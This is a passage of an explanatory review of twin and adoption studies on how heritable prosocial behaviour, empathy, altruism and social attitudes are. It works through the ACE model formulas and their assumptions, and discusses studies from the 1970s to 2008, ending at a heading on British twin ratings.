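# Twin and adoption studies of the heritability of prosociality and moral values

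## How comparing relatives separates genes from upbringing

Twin and adoption studies are the two classic methods of behavioural genetics, which studies why people differ in temperament, ability and conduct. Since the 1970s researchers have applied them to prosocial behaviour (behaviour meant to benefit others, such as helping, sharing and comforting), to empathy, and to political and moral values. People differ a good deal in all of these, but members of the same family tend to be alike, so considerate parents tend to have considerate children. This resemblance could come from the parents' genes, from the home they make, where a child sees how people treat one another, or from both. In an ordinary family the same two adults provide the genes and the home, so researchers cannot separate the two influences by observing ordinary families. They therefore look for relatives who share genes and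 upbringing in different proportions.

Twin and adoption studies try to explain variation. If a thousand adults fill in a questionnaire about how often they help strangers, their scores will differ, and the variance measures how much, as the average squared distance from the mean. A correlation, written r, measures how closely the scores of paired people go together, from 0, where one twin's score is no guide to the other's, to 1, where it predicts the other's exactly. Heritability is the share of the variance associated with genetic differences between people. It describes differences in one population at one time, so it doesn't measure what genes contribute to a trait that everyone shares. In *How to estimate heritability*, Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) distinguish narrow-sense heritability, which counts only genetic effects that add up one by one, from broad-sense heritability, which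 also includes effects that depend on combinations of genes.

The standard model divides the variance in a trait into three shares. A is the additive genetic share, the sum of many small effects of single genes. C, for "common", is the shared environment, meaning all non-genetic influences that make people who grow up in the same family more alike. E is the non-shared environment, everything non-genetic that makes them differ. Despite its name, E includes measurement error and, according to *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, random biological processes such as mutations in the body's cells. Whether an influence counts as C or E depends on whether it makes family members more alike or more different. A divorce that makes a girl more considerate and her brother more withdrawn therefore belongs to E, though both children lived through it.

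### The twin formulas

Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) come from one fertilised egg and share virtually all their DNA. *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour* (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequencing project on 381 Icelandic pairs, in which twins differed by a median of 14 mutations. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) come from two eggs and, like other full siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. They make a better comparison than ordinary siblings because, like identical twins, they share a womb, an age and a household.

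The derivation takes a few lines. Set the total variance at 1, so that A + C + E = 1. Whatever two twins have in common adds to their correlation. Identical twins have all the genetic effects and all the shared environment in common:

rMZ = A + C

Fraternal twins have the shared environment in common too, but only half of the additive genetic effects:

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one removes C and leaves A/2. Doubling gives the first formula, and putting A back into the line for rMZ gives the next:

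A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

Neither genes nor shared environment can make identical twins differ, so the distance between their correlation and 1 is the remaining share:

E = 1 − rMZ

In an invented example, helpfulness scores correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, C is (2 × 0.30) − 0.50 = 0.10, and E is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. In that population, 40% of the variance in helpfulness scores is associated with additive genetic differences, 10% with the shared environment, and 50% with everything else.

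Calculating A means doubling the difference between the two correlations, which also doubles any error in that difference. If chance had moved the correlations from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.55 and 0.25, the same formulas would give an A of 0.60 and a C just below zero; at 0.45 and 0.35, they would give 0.20 and 0.25. Small twin studies therefore give little information about the balance between A and C, even when they measure twin likeness fairly well. Unreliable questionnaires make a trait look both less heritable and less affected by the home. When a fifth of the variance in scores is random error, true correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 shrink to 0.40 and 0.24, which lowers A to 0.32 and C to 0.08 and raises E to 0.60.

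### What adoption adds

Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. A child and her birth mother share half of the additive genetic effects but no home, so doubling their correlation estimates A. The child shares a home with her adoptive parents and, if she was placed at random, is no more genetically similar to them than to strangers, so any resemblance between them suggests an effect of upbringing. The correlation between two unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family estimates C directly, without doubling or subtraction. With the shares from the worked example, the correlation should be 0.20 between a child and her birth mother and 0.10 between unrelated siblings.

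The correlation between adopted children and their adoptive parents reflects only those effects of the home that vary with the parents' own level of the trait, so it is not an estimate of C. A school or congregation that makes every child more generous, whatever the parents are like, adds to C but does not raise this correlation. The two measures also differ in scale. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, points out that an influence of the parent's own trait has to reach only one child to make parent and child alike, but has to reach both siblings to make them alike. If one parent's helpfulness correlates at 0.20 with that of each adopted child, this influence produces a correlation of only 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04, between two such children. A modest correlation between parent and child is therefore compatible with a very small C.

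Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies do not place babies at random, and Byrnes quotes a passage in which the psychologist Eric Turkheimer describes how babies of the best-off birth mothers tend to go to the most affluent adopters. With such selective placement, a child's resemblance to her adoptive parents partly reflects genes, and her resemblance to her birth parents partly reflects the kind of home she went to. The birth mother also carries the child and often cares for her in the first weeks, and any lasting effects of this look genetic in the mother's correlation with the child. The birth father's correlation avoids this problem, when researchers can find him. Adoption studies also usually cover only one country and one social class, and this narrow range of homes leaves less variance for upbringing to explain. A low C from adoptees therefore does not rule out large effects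 of severe poverty or neglect.

Adoption studies and twin studies have different faults. Adoptive siblings' resemblance can't be the result of people treating them as identical, and selective placement doesn't affect twins who grow up with their own parents. Agreement between the two designs is therefore stronger evidence than a larger sample of either.

### What the twin formulas assume

The twin formulas hold only under several assumptions, and each one, when it fails, shifts the estimates in a direction that algebra can predict.

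The most disputed assumption, the equal environments assumption, is that twin type itself does not lead parents, teachers and friends to treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If it does, the extra likeness raises only rMZ, and the formula doubles it and counts it as genetic. If 0.05 of the rMZ of 0.50 in the worked example came from such treatment, the true A would be 0.30 instead of 0.40, and C would be 0.15 instead of 0.10. Identical twins may also be treated more alike because of their own behavior. A strong-willed child may provoke strict parenting, and identical twins, who are more alike in strength of will, will then meet more similar parenting. Byrnes explains that this does not break the assumption, because the parenting is a response to the children's own genes, and heritability by definition includes whatever follows from them. Tests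 of the assumption have upheld it for most traits, though few critics regard the matter as closed.

The next requirement is random mating. When people have children with partners who resemble them on a trait (assortative mating), fraternal twins share more than half of the genetic effects on it. This raises their correlation, and in the formulas the increase is counted as shared environment. If fraternal twins in the example shared 60% of the additive effects, the same correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 would mean an A of 0.50 and a C of zero. When couples are strongly alike on a trait, a moderate C from twins alone is therefore weak evidence that upbringing affects it.

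The formulas also treat genetic effects as a sum, but some effects depend on how the two copies of one gene combine (dominance) or how several different genes combine (epistasis). Identical twins share all of these effects, while fraternal twins share only a quarter of those that depend on two variants together and an eighth of those that depend on three. Keller and Coventry (2005) calculated that where fraternal twins share a quarter of the non-additive effects, the estimate of A is too high by one and a half times the non-additive variance, and the estimate of C is too low by half of it. For example, an additive share of 0.25, a non-additive share of 0.10 and a shared environment of 0.15 produce correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, the same as in the worked example. So does a mixture with no additive effects, a non-additive share of about 0.27 and a shared environment of about 0.23.

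Studying more twins cannot decide between these mixtures. Keller and Coventry count five unknowns (the four shares of variance, and the fraction of non-additive effects that fraternal twins share) but only three equations. Researchers therefore fix two of the unknowns in advance. They set the fraction at a quarter, and they set the non-additive share to zero if rDZ is above half of rMZ, or C to zero if it is below. This convention gives the lowest C that the data allow. Assortative mating raises the estimate of C, and Keller and Coventry conclude that nobody can say in general whether published estimates of C are too high or too low.

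Twin studies also assume that genes have the same effect in every home. But a gene that makes children conform to the people around them, for example, might make a child helpful in a family that volunteers every weekend and unhelpful in one that scorns charity. Identical twins share both the gene and the home, so they match, while fraternal twins share the home but share the gene only half the time. The interaction therefore looks like an additive genetic effect and is counted in A, even though the gene's effect depends on the home. *Unmodeled GxE and rGE*, a short derivation based on a 2002 paper by Shaun Purcell, covers the related cases. Interaction between genes and the non-shared environment counts as E. When genes are correlated with the shared environment, as when kind parents pass on their genes and also provide a kind home, the overlap counts as C. When genes are correlated with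 experiences that each twin has separately, such as the friends a sociable child finds, the overlap counts as A.

Finally, twin studies assume that twins resemble other people on the trait. Hagenbeek and colleagues report that they mostly do, including in personality and health, although twins are born earlier and weigh less at birth.

### When fraternal twins look too unlike

Under the formulas, rDZ cannot be less than half of rMZ, because fraternal twins share half of A and all of C. In some studies, however, it is. For example, correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins would give an A of 0.70 and a C of −0.20. A share of variance cannot be negative, and genes cannot account for 70% of the variance when identical twins, who have the same genes, correlate at only 0.50.

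Non-additive genetic effects are one possible explanation. If C is zero and fraternal twins share a quarter of the non-additive effects, the equations give an additive share of 4rDZ − rMZ, or 0.10, and a non-additive share of 2rMZ − 4rDZ, or 0.40. The broad heritability is then 0.50, most of it due to combinations of genes. If so, more distant relatives should be even less alike than additive effects alone predict, because they share few of the same combinations. Personality research fits this pattern. A meta-analysis by Vukasović and Bratko, which *The genetics of neuroticism* summarises, put the heritability of personality at 47% in twin studies and 22% in family and adoption studies. Vukasović and Bratko attributed the gap to non-additive effects, but special treatment of identical twins would produce a gap in the same direction, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is correct.

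The problem can also come from the person who fills in the questionnaire. Parents of fraternal twins may exaggerate a small but real difference by rating one child as "the kind one" and the other as "the selfish one". Suppose helpfulness is purely additive, with true correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, and parents mark each twin down by a tenth of the other twin's score. The ratings then correlate at about 0.46 and 0.11, and the formulas give an A of 0.70 and a C of −0.24. Unlike non-additive genes, this contrast effect also makes the variance of the ratings differ between the two types of twins. It reduces the variance more for identical twins, because they are more alike, giving 0.89 in this example against 0.95 for fraternal twins.

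Saudino, Cherny and Plomin (2000), in *Parent ratings of temperament in twins*, tested whether non-additive genetic effects or contrast effects better explained low fraternal correlations. Parents of 196 same-sex pairs in Colorado rated their children's temperament four times between the ages of 14 and 36 months. Correlations were moderate for identical twins but near zero or negative for fraternal twins, some of them significantly so. Non-additive effects can lower a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative, so the negative correlations counted against a genetic explanation. Fraternal twins' ratings also had larger variances on nearly every scale, as contrast effects predict, and a model with contrast effects fitted best. When observers rated similar traits in the same children, fraternal twins were about half as alike as identical twins, as additive effects predict. The finding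 shows that researchers should check the variances before attributing a low fraternal correlation in parents' reports to non-additive genes. It does not show that parents distort ratings of kindness at later ages, because the children were toddlers and the scales covered traits such as shyness and activity.

Heritability estimates also depend on whether the same person rates both twins. A mother who rates both applies the same habits of judgement to each, and *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems* explains that this rater-specific variance inflates A and C. When each twin has a separate rater, or the twins rate themselves, this variance goes into E. A trait can therefore appear less heritable in adulthood than in childhood merely because mothers no longer do the rating.

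### Three laws and an average

By the end of the twentieth century researchers had applied these methods to so many traits that the results had become predictable. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, traces the observation back to 1976, when John Loehlin and Robert Nichols remarked on how uniform the gap between identical and fraternal twins was across abilities, personality and interests. In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), Turkheimer turned the pattern into three laws:

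1. All human behavioural traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes.
3. Genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behavioural traits unexplained.

In the terms of the twin model, Turkheimer's laws say that A is above zero, C is smaller than A, and E is large. The laws are generalisations with acknowledged exceptions, and Turkheimer spent most of the article warning against treating them as a triumph for genetics. Twins let researchers compare people who share all their genes with people who share half, without knowing how the genes work, but nobody can find pairs who have shared exactly all, or exactly half, of their experiences. Genes look like the more systematic cause partly because researchers have a better natural experiment for studying them. Still, under the first law, likeness between parents and the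 children they raise is not by itself evidence that the parents taught the trait. This applies to generosity as much as to depression, which was Turkheimer's example.

E is harder to interpret. In a review of 43 studies that measured differences between siblings' environments, Turkheimer and Mary Waldron found that E made up around half of the variance in outcomes, while the measured differences typically explained less than 2%. Turkheimer concluded that most of E comes from unsystematic effects of events, including events that siblings go through together. Families may therefore have a great deal of influence even when C is small, because they can affect each child in a different direction. In *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, Turkheimer later summarised the laws in milder terms, saying that behavioural differences are heritable "in a weak sense".

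*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) is the standard reference for the size of a typical estimate. It pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications. The average correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. The original studies reported an average heritability of 0.49 and an average C of 0.17, but applying the formulas to the average correlations gives about 0.60 and 0.04.

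The discrepancy comes largely from the convention that Keller and Coventry describe. Researchers report 2rDZ − rMZ as C when it is positive, but switch to a non-additive model and count C as zero when it is negative. Because the resulting estimates can err upwards but not downwards, averaging them overstates shared environment and understates heritability. Polderman and colleagues took the near-perfect two-to-one ratio in the correlations, and the 69% of traits compatible with it, as evidence against any substantial role for shared environment or non-additive effects. That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because shared environment and non-additive effects push the ratio in opposite directions and can cancel out, and small studies are compatible with almost any ratio. Polderman and colleagues themselves grant that consistency with the simple model does not prove it.

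The all-trait average also hides large differences between kinds of trait. Three of the categories in the meta-analysis lie close to prosociality and values:

| Traits | rMZ | rDZ | A by the formulas | C by the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Social interactions | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
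| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Personality follows the three laws closely. In the other two categories C exceeds A, contrary to the second law, and social values had one of the lowest heritabilities of any domain. This contrast is somewhat uncertain, because the fraternal correlation for social values comes from only 45 traits and has a standard error of 0.06. Calculating A doubles that error to 0.12, and A itself is only 0.16. Assortative mating could also explain part of the high C. The average does not represent humanity as a whole, since 34% of the studies used American samples and less than 6% used samples from Asia, Africa and South America combined.

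## The first twin questionnaires on altruism and social attitudes, 1974 to 2001

Before the 1970s, few psychologists looked for genetic influences on kindness or political opinion. Infants seem to care only about their own comfort, so psychologists who studied moral development asked how parents raise them to consider others. Evolutionary biologists asked how natural selection could favour behaviour that leaves an individual with fewer offspring. According to *Altruism and Genetics* (Rushton, Fulker and colleagues, 1984), neither group paid much attention to whether genetic differences partly explain why some people are more altruistic than others. Upbringing seemed an even likelier explanation for social attitudes, since they concern religion, law and party politics. Martin wrote in *Genetics of Sexual and Social Attitudes in Twins* (1978) that most social scientists would have guessed that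 culture did more than genes to form political opinions.

The geneticists who ran the first attitude studies had found almost no sign of shared environment (C) in personality. In *Genes, Culture and Personality*, Eaves, Eysenck and Martin (1989) recall turning to attitudes as the most likely place to find it.

### Social attitudes in London and Australia

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, had shown that people's answers to a public-opinion questionnaire vary along two main dimensions, from radical to conservative and from "toughminded" to "tenderminded". In 1970 and 1971 twins on the institute's volunteer register received a questionnaire of this kind by post. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as that the death penalty is barbaric, or that the average man can live a good enough life without religion. Eaves and Eysenck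 (1974) published the first genetic analysis in *Genetics and the development of social attitudes*, and Martin later gave fuller results for the 823 pairs. Additive genetic effects (A) accounted for 35% of the variance in radicalism, shared environment (C) for 31% and non-shared environment (E) for 33%. Models that left out either genes or shared environment did not fit the data. Two further London surveys, of 246 and 587 pairs, used different questionnaires and also found that each component accounted for roughly a third of the variance, although many twins took part in more than one survey.

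A much larger Australian survey therefore provided a better test. About 3,800 twin pairs circled "Yes", "?" or "No" beside 50 words and phrases, such as "birth control", "Bible truth" and "computer music". Among women, conservatism scores correlated at 0.64 for identical twins and 0.46 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give an A of 0.36 and a C of 0.28. Results for men were similar. The C estimates seemed to show the influence of the home that personality research had failed to find.

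But the formulas also count the effects of assortative mating as C, and couples resemble each other far more in their attitudes than in their personalities. Among 447 London couples, Eaves and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 for radicalism and 0.57 for toughmindedness, against 0.06 for extraversion. This resemblance does not seem to develop over years of marriage, since couples in a Virginia sample who had been married longer were hardly more similar than the others. The available estimate for Australia was 0.68, from only 103 couples.

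With correlations this high, assortative mating could account for all of C. Suppose that conservatism in women has an A of 0.64 and no C. If people have chosen partners by their attitudes for generations, the correlation between partners' genetic values is the heritability times the correlation between their attitudes, 0.64 × 0.68, or about 0.43. Their children then share (1 + 0.43)/2, or about 72%, of the genetic effects instead of 50%. The predicted correlation between fraternal twins is 0.72 × 0.64 = 0.46, the same as the observed correlation.

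In 1986 Martin, Eaves and colleagues published a formal version of this argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using data from more than 4,500 pairs of twins. *Are politics in your DNA?*, by Pincock, describes the data as a sideline to Martin's work on disease. They extended the usual model to include the correlation between spouses and a direct path from the parents' attitudes to the child's. For the Australian twins, a model with genes and no culture fitted well, while one with culture and no genes fitted badly. The estimated path from parents' attitudes to children's was −0.02, effectively zero, and genetic differences accounted for 56% of the variance in men and 69% in women. The London results for radicalism were less clear. In men, genes accounted for 72% of the variance and culture for none. In women, genes accounted for 24% and culture for 12%, and the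 model could not assign another 21% to either. Martin, Eaves and colleagues concluded that family resemblance in attitudes was largely genetic and that there was little evidence of parents passing on their views by teaching or example.

This conclusion depends on how people choose their partners. Eaves and colleagues tried a rival model, in which spouses match in the environmental influences on their attitudes, such as a common religious background, rather than in the attitudes themselves. This kind of matching does not make fraternal twins genetically more alike. The rival model fitted the Australian correlations about as well as the genetic one, with an A of 0.36 and, by its equations, a C of roughly 0.26. It required spouses to match perfectly in the relevant influences, which Eaves and colleagues thought not so implausible for something like religious affiliation. The data from these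 twins and couples therefore cannot show whether the home explains a quarter of the variance in conservatism or none of it. Answering that would require data on other relatives, especially adopted children.

Some details suggest that the home has a real influence. Identical and fraternal twins were almost equally likely to belong to the same religious tradition, so genes can have little to do with whether a person is Catholic or Protestant, though they seemed to matter for how devout that person is. In the Australian data, C also tended to be higher for the items most closely tied to general conservatism (correlations of 0.58 in women and 0.52 in men), while A showed no such pattern. Families may teach children which opinions go together more than they fix any single opinion. But assortative mating could produce the same pattern if couples match most closely on the items that define conservatism.

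Critics have also objected to the word "genetic". Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, argue that cultural transmission from parent to child can produce correlations between relatives that look like genetic inheritance, and that a heritability estimate doesn't show that any genetic mechanism exists. The first point applies less to the 1986 analysis than to most twin studies, because its model included a path for such transmission and the estimated effect was small. The second point still holds, because a gene that affects how anxious people are, or how long they stay at school, would add to the heritability of conservatism without having anything to do with politics. Political scientists took little notice of these results until 2005.

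### Empathy and altruism

The earliest figures on kindness came from data that researchers had collected for other purposes. In the 1976 study by Loehlin and Nichols, 850 pairs of twins had rated themselves on a range of traits, including a cluster that ran from cruel, inconsiderate and impatient to kind, considerate and patient. Scores on this cluster correlated at 0.26 for identical twins and 0.04 for fraternal twins. In *Principles in his nature which interest him in the fortune of others…* (1981), Matthews, Batson and colleagues reused an adjective checklist that middle-aged male twins had already filled in. They built an index of empathic concern, meaning concern for people in need, from words such as "helpful", "sympathetic" and (counted negatively) "selfish", and checked it against an established empathy questionnaire in 88 students. Twins' scores on the index correlated at 0.41 for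 114 identical pairs and 0.05 for 116 fraternal pairs. The twins had grown up together but no longer lived together, so their current households could not explain the similarity.

Rushton and colleagues ran the first large study designed for the purpose. In January 1982 they posted questionnaires to about 1,400 adult pairs on the London register and received usable answers from 573. The altruism scale asked how often people had done each of 20 things, such as giving a stranger directions or donating blood. The empathy scale measured emotional empathy, the sharing of other people's feelings, with 33 items such as "I like to watch people open presents". A nurturance scale of 16 items covered the wish to look after others. A fuller report in 1986 added aggressiveness and assertiveness. The correlations below come from 296 identical and 179 same-sex fraternal pairs:

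| Scale | rMZ | rDZ | A by the formulas | C by the formulas | E by the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| Empathy | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.68 | −0.14 | 0.46 |
| Nurturance | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.51 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.72 | −0.32 | 0.60 |
| Assertiveness | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.64 | −0.12 | 0.48 |

On every scale C is negative and A is larger than the correlation between identical twins, so the figures cannot be true shares of variance. The older studies have the same problem. The formulas give a C of −0.18 for Loehlin and Nichols's kindness cluster and −0.31 for Matthews and colleagues' index. High heritabilities from this period, such as the 72% that Rushton and colleagues calculated for Matthews's data, are therefore unreliable. Rushton and colleagues warned that the formula can overestimate heritability.

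Chance may partly explain the negative estimates of C. With 179 fraternal pairs, the standard error of C is about 0.15, so only the estimate for aggressiveness is at least two standard errors below zero. The five scales are also not independent tests, because the same people completed all of them. But C was also negative in the two earlier studies, which used different twins and different questions.

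Non-additive genetic effects are a more interesting possibility. If fraternal twins share a quarter of these effects and C is zero, the correlations give an additive share of 0.26 and a non-additive share of 0.28 for empathy, and 0.07 and 0.42 for nurturance. Broad heritability then equals the identical twins' correlation, about a half. Even this model fails for aggressiveness, because it gives an additive share of −0.24. If the cause were instead special treatment of identical twins, and genetic effects on nurturance were purely additive with an A of 0.28, the treatment would have to add 0.21 to their correlation.

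A contrast effect is also possible, even though no parent did the rating, because a twin may judge herself against her sister ("she's the soft-hearted one"). Among the women, the empathy correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, but the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 24.3 and 24.5. This counts against a strong contrast effect, though a sample of this size could easily miss a mild one.

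Opposite-sex twins produced the oddest results. Their altruism scores correlated at 0.28, much like those of other fraternal twins, but their empathy scores correlated at −0.24 and their nurturance scores at −0.10. Shared genes and a shared home can't make a correlation negative, but Martin had shown earlier that competition between siblings can. A brother and sister may well try to differ from each other in tenderness. With 98 pairs, the negative correlations could also be due to chance.

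The study's best-known conclusion is that genes account for about half the variance in altruism, empathy and nurturance, and the shared environment for almost none. Rushton and colleagues took these figures from a model fitted to all 573 pairs, including the opposite-sex pairs. The model fitted the altruism data well, attributing 51% of the variance to genes, 2% to the shared environment and 47% to the nonshared environment, but it clearly failed to fit the data for empathy and nurturance. When Rushton and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, which left out the opposite-sex pairs, the fit improved, but the estimates for empathy differed between the sexes. Genes accounted for 57% of the variance in women and 30% in men, and the shared environment for none in women and 18% in men. The male figures come from only 136 pairs and are very uncertain. Within this sample, the claim that upbringing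 makes no difference was therefore well supported only for the altruism scale.

In *The heritability of characteristics associated with dispositional empathy*, Davis, Luce and Kraus (1994) used the adjectives that more than 800 pairs of twins had chosen to describe themselves to test whether the different parts of empathy have the same origins. They found significant heritability for empathic concern and personal distress (feeling upset when others suffer), but not for perspective taking, a part of cognitive empathy. They suggested that a general emotional temperament might underlie the heritable parts. But an estimate that misses statistical significance may still be close to one that reaches it, so the study is weak evidence that genes influence cognitive empathy less than emotional empathy.

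### A contrary result from Minnesota

In a University of Minnesota study of adult male twins, *Altruism and antisocial behavior*, Krueger, Hicks and McGue (2001) attributed differences in altruism mainly to shared and non-shared environments. In the late 1990s altruism had seemed to be like other personality traits, moderately heritable and little affected by the home. The study attributed differences in antisocial behaviour mainly to genes and non-shared environments, and found no correlation between antisocial behaviour and altruism. Altruism was associated with a disposition to positive emotions, and antisocial behaviour with negative emotions and poor self-restraint. If this is right, researchers cannot learn why people differ in helpfulness by simply reversing the findings of the much larger literature on aggression and crime.

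The disagreement with the London study may come partly from what each study measured. The nurturance scale came from a general personality inventory, and Matthews and colleagues used trait adjectives, so both unsurprisingly gave results typical of personality. Krueger and colleagues treated altruism as separate from personality traits and tested which traits correlated with it. Helping also depends on opportunity and habit, which brothers may get from the same home or congregation. Of the five London scales, the one that counted helpful acts had the highest fraternal correlation and the C closest to zero, but it gave no positive evidence of shared environment. The difference in measures can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

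The samples also differed, since about 70% of the London twins were women and all the Minnesota twins were men. The London men's empathy scores do hint at a role for the home. But a later study by Rushton, of attitudes to social responsibility, found the opposite pattern, with the home accounting for 40% of the variance in women and none in men, according to Innovations Report's *Study shows ’social responsibility’ and ’social glue’ is in the genes*. Because the sex difference reversed between studies, it is more likely to be noise than a real difference in how the home affects sons and daughters.

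Low statistical power makes such noise likely. Martin calculated that if A accounts for 40% of the variance and C and E for 30% each, and half the pairs are identical, a study needs 966 pairs for a 95% chance of rejecting a model that leaves out C. With about a third as many pairs, the chance is 50%. Matthews and colleagues had 230 pairs, fewer than the number needed for even a 50% chance, and the London study had 573, which is between the two thresholds. The London estimate of C for altruism was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with a true value of about 0.25. The early studies therefore did not rule out a moderate influence of the home on altruism. The Minnesota result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but one study of men cannot establish it.

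### Volunteers who describe themselves

All these samples were made up of volunteers. The London register recruited through appeals in the media, and its members came mostly from middle-class and upper-middle-class families, which probably narrowed the range of homes and so lowered C. Relying on volunteers is a further problem in a study of altruism, because answering a stranger's questions is itself a small act of help. The 1982 mailing contained nearly 300 questions, and a pair counted only if both twins answered them.

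An extreme case shows the likely effect. Suppose that the true correlations are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, so that A is 0.50 and C is zero, and that only twins of above-average helpfulness reply. Among the pairs in which both twins reply, the correlations fall to about 0.27 and 0.11, and the formulas give an A of 0.32 and a C of −0.05. This kind of selection makes altruism look less heritable than it is and can produce a slightly negative C.

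In the register's defence, Martin reported that most of its averages and variances did not differ markedly from those of carefully randomised samples, and Rushton and colleagues found that scores on their three scales had about the same average and spread as in earlier research. The extreme selection described above would have reduced the spread by more than a third, so it is unlikely to have occurred. Milder selection could have gone unnoticed, especially because the earlier research also relied on people willing to fill in questionnaires.

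Self-report is the more serious weakness. Most people want to be thought kind, and on a questionnaire they can claim to be kind without helping anyone. To address this, Eisenberg, Miller and colleagues (1989) measured people's concern with how others judge them alongside their reported sympathy, and then gave them a chance to help someone. Scores on the altruism scale used by Rushton and colleagues do correlate with ratings by peers and with behaviour in staged situations. Rushton and colleagues also corrected for the unreliability of the questions, which raised A for altruism from 51% to 60%. This correction removes random error but not any consistent tendency to flatter oneself.

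The tendency to describe oneself too favorably may be heritable. Eysenck's personality questionnaire includes a "lie" scale, which identifies people who give implausibly virtuous answers. As Feldman and Ramachandran recount, Eaves and colleagues found a significant genetic component in its scores and no sign of shared environmental influence. Rushton and colleagues reported the same pattern for altruism. Some of the heritability of self-reported altruism could therefore reflect a heritable wish to appear good. Twin correlations from questionnaires alone cannot show how much, so researchers had to observe people's behavior.

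## Watching what people do: children's helping and adults' money games, 1992 to 2020

From the 1990s, twin researchers asked parents and teachers to rate children, staged small accidents in front of toddlers to see whether they would help, and later paid adults to play games in which generosity costs money. A mother or teacher has less reason to exaggerate a person's kindness than the person herself does, and watching someone when help is needed measures behavior directly. Researchers have little choice but to rely on ratings and observation with two-year-olds, who can't fill in a questionnaire. But a parent who rates both twins is likely to compare them, which can bias the ratings, and one act on one day is a poor guide to what a person usually does.

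### Staged accidents in Colorado

Since at least 1992 the psychologist Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues have studied toddlers' empathy by having adults pretend to be hurt. *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 2008) reported the largest such study up to then, with 230 identical and 179 fraternal twin pairs from Colorado. Examiners saw the children at home and then in a laboratory at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At home an examiner pretended to shut her finger in a suitcase, and the mother pretended to hurt her knee while getting up from the floor. In the laboratory the mother caught her finger in a clipboard and the examiner bumped into a chair. Each time, the adult rubbed the sore place, made sounds of pain for 30 seconds and recovered over the next 30. The adults avoided eye contact with the child so as not to ask for help, and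 they waited until the other twin was elsewhere.

Observers scored the reactions from video, with a different observer for each twin so that nobody could judge a child by comparison with the other twin. They scored empathic concern, from no reaction to a sustained expression of sympathy, and "hypothesis testing", the child's attempts to find out what was wrong, from a glance at the injury to questions such as "Did you pinch it?" Knafo and colleagues treated concern as the emotional side of empathy and hypothesis testing as the cognitive side. The observers also noted whether the child did anything to help, such as patting the victim, fetching a bandage or hitting the clipboard. At 14 months, 19% of children helped their mother at least once and 10% helped the examiner. At 36 months, 53% helped their mother and 18% helped the examiner.

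At 14 and 20 months, identical and fraternal twins were about equally alike in empathy, with average correlations of roughly 0.3. At 24 and 36 months, the identical twins were about as alike as before, but the fraternal correlation had fallen to about 0.2. Under the twin formulas, C therefore fell and A rose. Knafo and colleagues estimated the shares in two ways, first with a common factor, which captures only what the four scores (concern and hypothesis testing, each towards the mother and the examiner) have in common, and then with the average of the four scores.

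| Age | Common factor: A | C | E | Average score: A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 20 months | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 36 months | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Both analyses show the same trend, but the heritability of empathy at 36 months is 47% for the common factor and 25% for the average score in the same children. The average includes variation specific to single scores, including random error, which mostly adds to E, while the common factor excludes most of it. The 47% therefore applies to an underlying disposition and the 25% to the behaviour that observers recorded. The estimates are also imprecise. At 24 months, the 95% interval for the common factor runs from zero to 0.74 for A and from zero to 0.63 for C.

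A large C at 14 months may reflect the mothers' acting rather than parents having taught their children to care. Both twins watched the same mother, so one who cried out convincingly may have drawn more concern from both, which would count as shared environment. Reviewers judged 95% of the mothers' performances credible, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out. Differences in acting also don't obviously explain why C would fall as the children grew older.

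The evidence for heritability was much weaker for helping. Heritability was 17% at 14 months, zero at 20, 9% at 24 and 24% at 36, and the non-shared environment (E) never accounted for less than 66% of the variance. Children who showed more empathy were somewhat more likely to help (the correlations ran from 0.12 to 0.29), but most of this link was attributable to the non-shared environment. A child may notice an accident and help one day, but ignore the same accident on another day.

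Disagreement between observers was not the main source of this instability. Two observers who scored the same video agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 for concern, 0.79 for hypothesis testing and 0.91 for helping. But even an accurately scored observation could be a poor guide to how the same child behaved on another occasion. A child's concern for her mother at home and in the laboratory correlated at only 0.24 on average, and her concern for the examiner at 0.16.

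### Ratings of British twins

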